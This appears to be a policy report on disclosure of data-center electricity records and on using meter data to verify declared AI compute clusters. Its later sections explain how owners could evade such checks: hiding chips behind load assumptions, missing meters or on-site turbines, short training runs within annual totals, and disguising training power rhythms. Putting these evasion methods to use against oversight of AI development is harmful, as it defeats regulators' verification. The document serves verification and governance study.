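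Meta was more successful at withholding records in Louisiana. In July 2026, an administrative law judge ordered the company to give opponents of a proposed group of gas plants project information it had withheld, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Transparency Win* (2026). State regulators then overturned the order, so the opponents had to assess Meta's expected electricity needs without the underlying records (Baton Rouge Business Report's *Meta prevails as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records*). The dispute concerned evidence in a utility case, so it sets no rule for public records requests.

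Other states have clearer rules:

- Texas lets public power utilities withhold customers' billing, contract and usage information as a competitive matter, as a letter from the Texas Attorney General explains. A request to a city-owned utility there would probably fail, even for an annual total.
- In Washington State, a company can't block release just by proving that a record is a trade secret, according to Stoel Rives' *Washington Supreme Court Confirms Standard for Injunctive Relief*. It must also show that disclosure would clearly be against the public interest and cause serious, irreparable damage.
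- Ohio lawmakers passed a measure that shields big projects such as data centers from public records laws. Officials who release protected information could face criminal charges, McDowell News' *Left in the Dark* reports.
- Nebraska passed a law in April 2026 that requires data centers to report their monthly electricity use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*. Residents can ask for those reports, but the state's exemptions may still apply.

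The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Trade-Secret Exemptions From Public-Disclosure Laws* proposes that Congress bar trade secret claims for data centers' projected and actual energy use.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers had such an agreement, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Wisconsin Watch found them in four of seven major projects. Companies and officials say the agreements protect corporate secrets and let them negotiate freely. Critics quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) say the agreements give developers an advantage as they move from county to county looking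 for the best deal.

A city normally can't exempt information from a public records law by signing a contract. In The Dalles, the newspaper argued that the city's agreement with Google did not cover water use, because the city measured the water itself and did not get the figure from Google (Deschutes River Alliance's *The Dalles sues to keep Google's water use a secret* (2021)).

The agreements can still make disclosure less likely. If officials keep a project secret until the developer has bought the land, the public doesn't know which records to request. An agreement may also require the city to warn the company about a request, which gives the company time to object or fund a lawsuit. At the federal level, a signed agreement would help an operator prove that it keeps its electricity use private, as Exemption 4 requires.

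Some politicians are trying to restrict these agreements. Spotlight PA (2026) found that Pennsylvania officials, including members of Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, had signed at least eight for data centers. On August 18, 2026, Shapiro barred agencies under his control from using them. When the Williamsport Sun-Gazette (2026) asked how the order affected municipal agreements, a spokesperson did not answer directly. In March, as part of a Senate inquiry, Blumenthal (2026) had asked state utility commissions about agreements that restrict disclosure of data centers' energy use.

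### Sharing between agencies

Even when a figure is exempt from public release, one agency may be able to give it to another. The Paperwork Reduction Act lets federal agencies share survey answers unless another law forbids it, as CIPSEA often does. Staff at the receiving agency face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as staff at the collecting agency. FERC could therefore refuse the reporter's request and still give the campus's electricity use to an agency checking the AI developer's declaration.

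The Dalles did something similar on a small scale. Before the vote on the water agreement, city staff showed Google's figures to a council member who had complained about the secrecy. The member then supported the agreement and said that only those voting on it needed to know. Residents still could not check whether the figures justified that support.

Sharing between state and federal agencies takes more care, because each applies its own records law to its copy. If a state commission sent the campus's hourly readings to FERC, state secrecy rules would not automatically protect FERC's copy, and FERC would need a federal exemption to withhold it. The commission could ask FERC to promise confidentiality in writing before sending the readings. That promise would strengthen FERC's case for withholding them under Exemption 4.

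## Can electricity records show whether a declared AI cluster is what its owner says?

Electricity records can expose an owner who declares far fewer chips than a site runs, but a smaller understatement is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in how heavily the chips are used. The 15-minute or hourly readings that utilities usually keep also can't show whether the chips were training a model. Checking a declaration against these records requires the owner to have made one, and no federal rule has required that since Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

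### From chips to megawatts

An agency that had a declaration and could obtain the site's records would take five steps:

1. Match the declared cluster to an address, then to every utility account and substation that serves it.
2. Convert the declared number of chips into an expected average power.
3. Add the output of on-site generators to the utility's deliveries, and subtract any power the site sold.
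4. Compare the expected and recorded figures over the same dates, allowing for chips that arrived or left partway through.
5. Investigate any gap too large for ordinary uncertainty to explain.

Matching should become easier for new sites of 50 MW or more, because FERC has approved a large load registry in PJM's region, 商傳媒 reports. For older sites, an agency could start from satellite images, which FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats as a form of independent verification. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, according to its *Methodology*. It estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It sometimes can't tell who rents the computers in a building, even after analyzing the building thoroughly.

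The expected power comes from a short formula:

average power = number of chips × power per chip × PUE × average load

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and the network. Average load is the power the equipment draws as a fraction of its rated maximum. It differs from utilization, which measures how much computing a server does. Smith and colleagues assume 80 percent utilization for training, which would put the 10-kilowatt server described earlier at a load of 60 percent, because it draws less than its rated power even when busy.

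Nvidia rates its eight-H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own 0.7 kW rating by 1.74, a factor it derives from a newer Nvidia system, and gets a similar 1.2 kW. The same factor puts Nvidia's B200, which can draw about 1.2 kW by itself, at 2.1 kW. A declaration therefore has to name the chip model, since about 62,000 B200s need as much power as 100,000 H100s.

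A declaration also has to define what counts as a chip. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200s, but Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention 50,000 "GB200" chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. An agency that took the name literally would expect twice the actual power use and could overlook a hidden cluster as big as the declared one.

### A 30 MW gap

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 H100s at a site with a PUE of 1.25, and the agency assumes an average load of 80 percent:

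100,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.25 × 0.80 = 130,000 kW, or 130 MW

The utility and generator records show that the site used 1.40 TWh during the year, an average of 160 MW. The extra 30 MW would run about 23,000 more H100s at the same load. At 40 percent of their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the 2023 order's reporting threshold for most models, in about nine weeks.

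The developer could reply that its chips ran at a higher load. At 95 percent load, the declared chips would draw 154 MW, and the remaining gap would equal the draw of only 3,500 chips. The table shows how many undeclared H100s the same 1.40 TWh would imply under different assumptions.

| Average load | PUE of 1.14 | PUE of 1.25 | PUE of 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 80,000 | 64,000 | 46,000 |
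| 80 percent | 35,000 | 23,000 | 10,000 |
| 95 percent | 13,500 | 3,500 | None |

These ranges are realistic. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of about 1.14 for facilities serving AI equipment, while Epoch AI assumes 1.4 at peak for sites not owned by a hyperscale company. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, so a year at 95 percent would be unusual.

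The agency can determine the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) by reading the site's own meters. Load is harder to verify, because the best evidence for it is the developer's server logs, and a developer hiding chips has an incentive to claim a high load.

That claim has a cost, though, since chips that ran hard all year must have been computing something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which an inspector adds up the computing that declared jobs needed and checks whether it covers nearly all of what the chips did. The inspector converts each job into chip-hours:

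chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

At 40 percent efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million H100-hours. The declared cluster provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use only 4 percent of them. The developer would have to attribute the rest to other training runs, experiments and answers to users, and an inspector could rerun samples of that work.

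Even an honest declaration may not exactly match the number of operations a cluster performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Lower power use than expected would also matter to a government worried that someone had declared chips and then sent them abroad. But at the idle power that Smith and colleagues assume, the site would draw only about 33 MW with all 100,000 chips present but unused. A reading well below that would suggest that some chips were switched off or missing.

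### How small a cluster could the check find?

The answer depends on how precisely the agency knows the power each chip should use. If an honest site could use anything from a low to a high figure per chip, the largest number of chips an owner could hide is

hidden chips = declared chips × (high ÷ low − 1)

If a cluster's load could be anywhere between 60 and 80 percent, its owner could run a third more chips than declared without electricity records revealing them, even if the utility's meter were perfect and everything else were known. For example, 133,000 chips at 60 percent load use about the same electricity as 100,000 chips at 80 percent.

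If the agency could narrow the expected power per chip to within 2 percent either way, the number would fall to about 4,100 H100s. That many could still perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40 percent efficiency, so electricity records probably couldn't rule out a single reportable training run, though they could rule out a second cluster of the declared size.

The number of chips an owner could hide grows with the size of the site. With the same 2 percent uncertainty, 410 chips could go undetected at a 10,000-chip site and 41,000 at a million-chip site, so a very large declared campus may be the easiest place to conceal a cluster.

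Estimates are much less certain without meter data. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's computing power draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources implied between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Even a utility's annual total for a site would be a big improvement, although it would measure electricity use instead of capacity.

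Utility records are less useful for finding a cluster that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them, five of which include monitoring power consumption to find hidden sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night. A utility would notice that, but it couldn't tell from the load alone whether the customer was an AI data center or, say, a paper mill.

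### The same energy can do different amounts of work

Even if all the chips are accounted for, the owner may have used them for undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a perfect energy reading could not rule out.

Electricity records are difficult to interpret because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. Most of that difference came from the number format, since an 8-bit calculation takes much less energy than a 32-bit one. Within the 16-bit format, energy use still varied by a factor of two, mostly because of the numbers the chip was multiplying.

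In the worst case, an inspector who knew the total energy and the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. It is an upper limit that an owner might not be able to reach. In a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the machine's capacity without raising total energy above what the declared work alone could use.

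More checks narrow the range considerably:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also what the declared work costs when rerun on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI model layers tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was already warm and loaded with data | 0.059 |

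The 0.34 figure holds only if the inspector knows how fast the chip's clock was running, which no deployable method can yet establish independently. Without that knowledge, rerunning the work hardly helps. These results are all for single chips. The researchers leave open how to calculate the limit for a whole facility, where an owner can also choose how to spread the declared work among thousands of chips.

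### Training has a rhythm

When thousands of chips train one model together, they compute, then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving users produces a more irregular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter at the edge of a facility could detect the training cycle.

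In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It still worked when the main training run used only a fifth of the computing power, so other tenants would not necessarily mask it. But the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A utility's 15-minute reading averages over a period 1,800 times longer than that half-second limit, which erases the rhythm.

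Testing each five-minute period with a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce almost three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day of readings, which cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1 percent per day. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the day-long test caught 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. An owner might do that much extra computing to avoid a ban, but probably not to avoid some paperwork.

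These results come from a model of data center power that the researchers had no large-facility measurements to test against. Some honest work, such as processing large batches of text in regular cycles, could also trigger the alarm. Batteries or other equipment that smooths a site's power could remove the signal before it reaches the meter, and operators may install it only to protect the grid. The agency would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

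Sensors closer to the chips have produced stronger evidence:

- *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used five-second recordings of the current drawn by an H200, a later version of the H100. The method distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, though some disguises reduced its success.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 doing its declared work and then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

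Kimpson also found that the monitor could miss hidden training if the owner ran some training while the inspector was recording the declared work. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an agency would have to monitor a sample of chips or respond only when several chips triggered alarms together.

Inspectors could also use evidence other than electricity records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that pass into and out of a cluster. That record could help an inspector check the declared jobs, but it would not reveal a second, undeclared cluster.

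### Why a megawatt threshold ages

A regulator might prefer to define a large cluster by its power draw, since utilities can measure megawatts but not operations per second. The table converts the 2023 order's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second into power, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, full load and a PUE of 1.25.

| Chip | Chips needed | Power per chip, with server and network | Site power |
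|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 160,000 | 0.70 kW | 140 MW |
| H100 | 50,500 | 1.3 kW | 82 MW |
| B200 | 20,000 | 2.1 kW | 52 MW |

Each newer chip uses more power but does much more work with it. With 16-bit numbers, all the site figures would roughly double, but the trend would be the same.

If a regulator had set the threshold at 82 MW when the H100 was the leading chip, an owner of B200s could exceed the original computing limit by more than half without having to report. An owner of A100s would have to report a cluster with only about 60 percent of that limit. Updating the figure for each new chip would help with new clusters, but many sites will contain both old and new hardware.

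Load further complicates the conversion. An H100 cluster at the computing threshold would average only 49 MW at 60 percent load, so a rule based on annual consumption would need a lower limit than one based on capacity.

It makes more sense to use a low power threshold to decide which sites must answer questions, then apply the computing threshold to their answers. This may cover some factories and ordinary data centers, but they could quickly show that they had no large AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that computing thresholds will have to fall as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations. The equivalent power would then fall toward levels that many ordinary businesses use.

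### When the records mislead

Counting other tenants' electricity raises the estimate of a developer's chips, while leaving out on-site power lowers it. At the hypothetical 100 MW campus, the AI developer's computers average 60 MW, which at 80 percent load would be about 58,000 H100s. An agency that attributed the whole campus to the developer would estimate 77,000 and suspect a hidden cluster, when the difference came from the bank's electricity use. If the agency also left out the turbines and used only the utility's 70 MW, it would estimate 54,000, which is close to the correct number only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

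Utility records can also miss a real cluster if it generates power on site. ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* reports that xAI ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee before getting its full grid connection. Utility records from that period would have understated the site's consumption.

A missing account has the same effect. If the 160 MW site in the earlier example had four equal grid connections and the agency found only three, the records would show 120 MW. That is less than the 130 MW expected from the declared chips, so the agency would see no excess, even though the missing connection could supply about 31,000 H100s.

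An annual total can hide a short training run even when the meters and chip count are correct. Suppose the 100,000 H100s serve users at 40 percent load for most of the year, then train a model at 80 percent load for 30 days. At 40 percent efficiency, they could perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations during the run. The site's electricity use for those 30 days doubles, from 46,800 to 93,600 MWh, but its annual total rises by only 8 percent, an increase that new customers could easily cause. Monthly figures would show the increase, and hourly readings would show when it began and ended, but neither would prove that training caused it.

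A different record would help with each of these problems, and several existing legal powers could supply them.

| Problem | Record that would help | Most promising legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Several tenants | A tenant list and rack meter readings | The Defense Production Act, if Congress extends it |
| Several meters | Every account and substation serving the site | An order to the utility from a state commission, or from FERC if investors own the utility |
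| On-site power | Generator output and fuel use | EIA's existing power plant forms, or an order to the operator under EIA's 1974 powers |
| A short training run | Hourly meter readings | An order to the utility from a state commission or FERC |
| Training or other use | At least two readings a second | A grid operator's tariff |

The table omits EIA's proposed survey because the survey's confidentiality pledge would prevent an agency from using a site's answers to check a declaration.

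Hourly data are the most realistic goal for now, and they would settle many questions about dates and peak demand. State commissions and FERC could probably justify requesting them for grid planning, but perhaps not just to check an AI declaration.

The Southwest Power Pool's tariff, which requires high-speed measuring devices for new large loads, comes closest to providing the data needed to look for AI training. If the devices store continuous readings, rather than only a few seconds around each disturbance, they could be fast enough for the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested. NERC has also proposed reliability standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW on lines above 100 kilovolts, 商傳媒 reports.

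Sensors attached to individual chips would need a stronger legal basis. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect premises and demand records, but permanently wiring a monitor into a company's servers goes well beyond either. An agency would probably need the owner's consent or a new law to install one.
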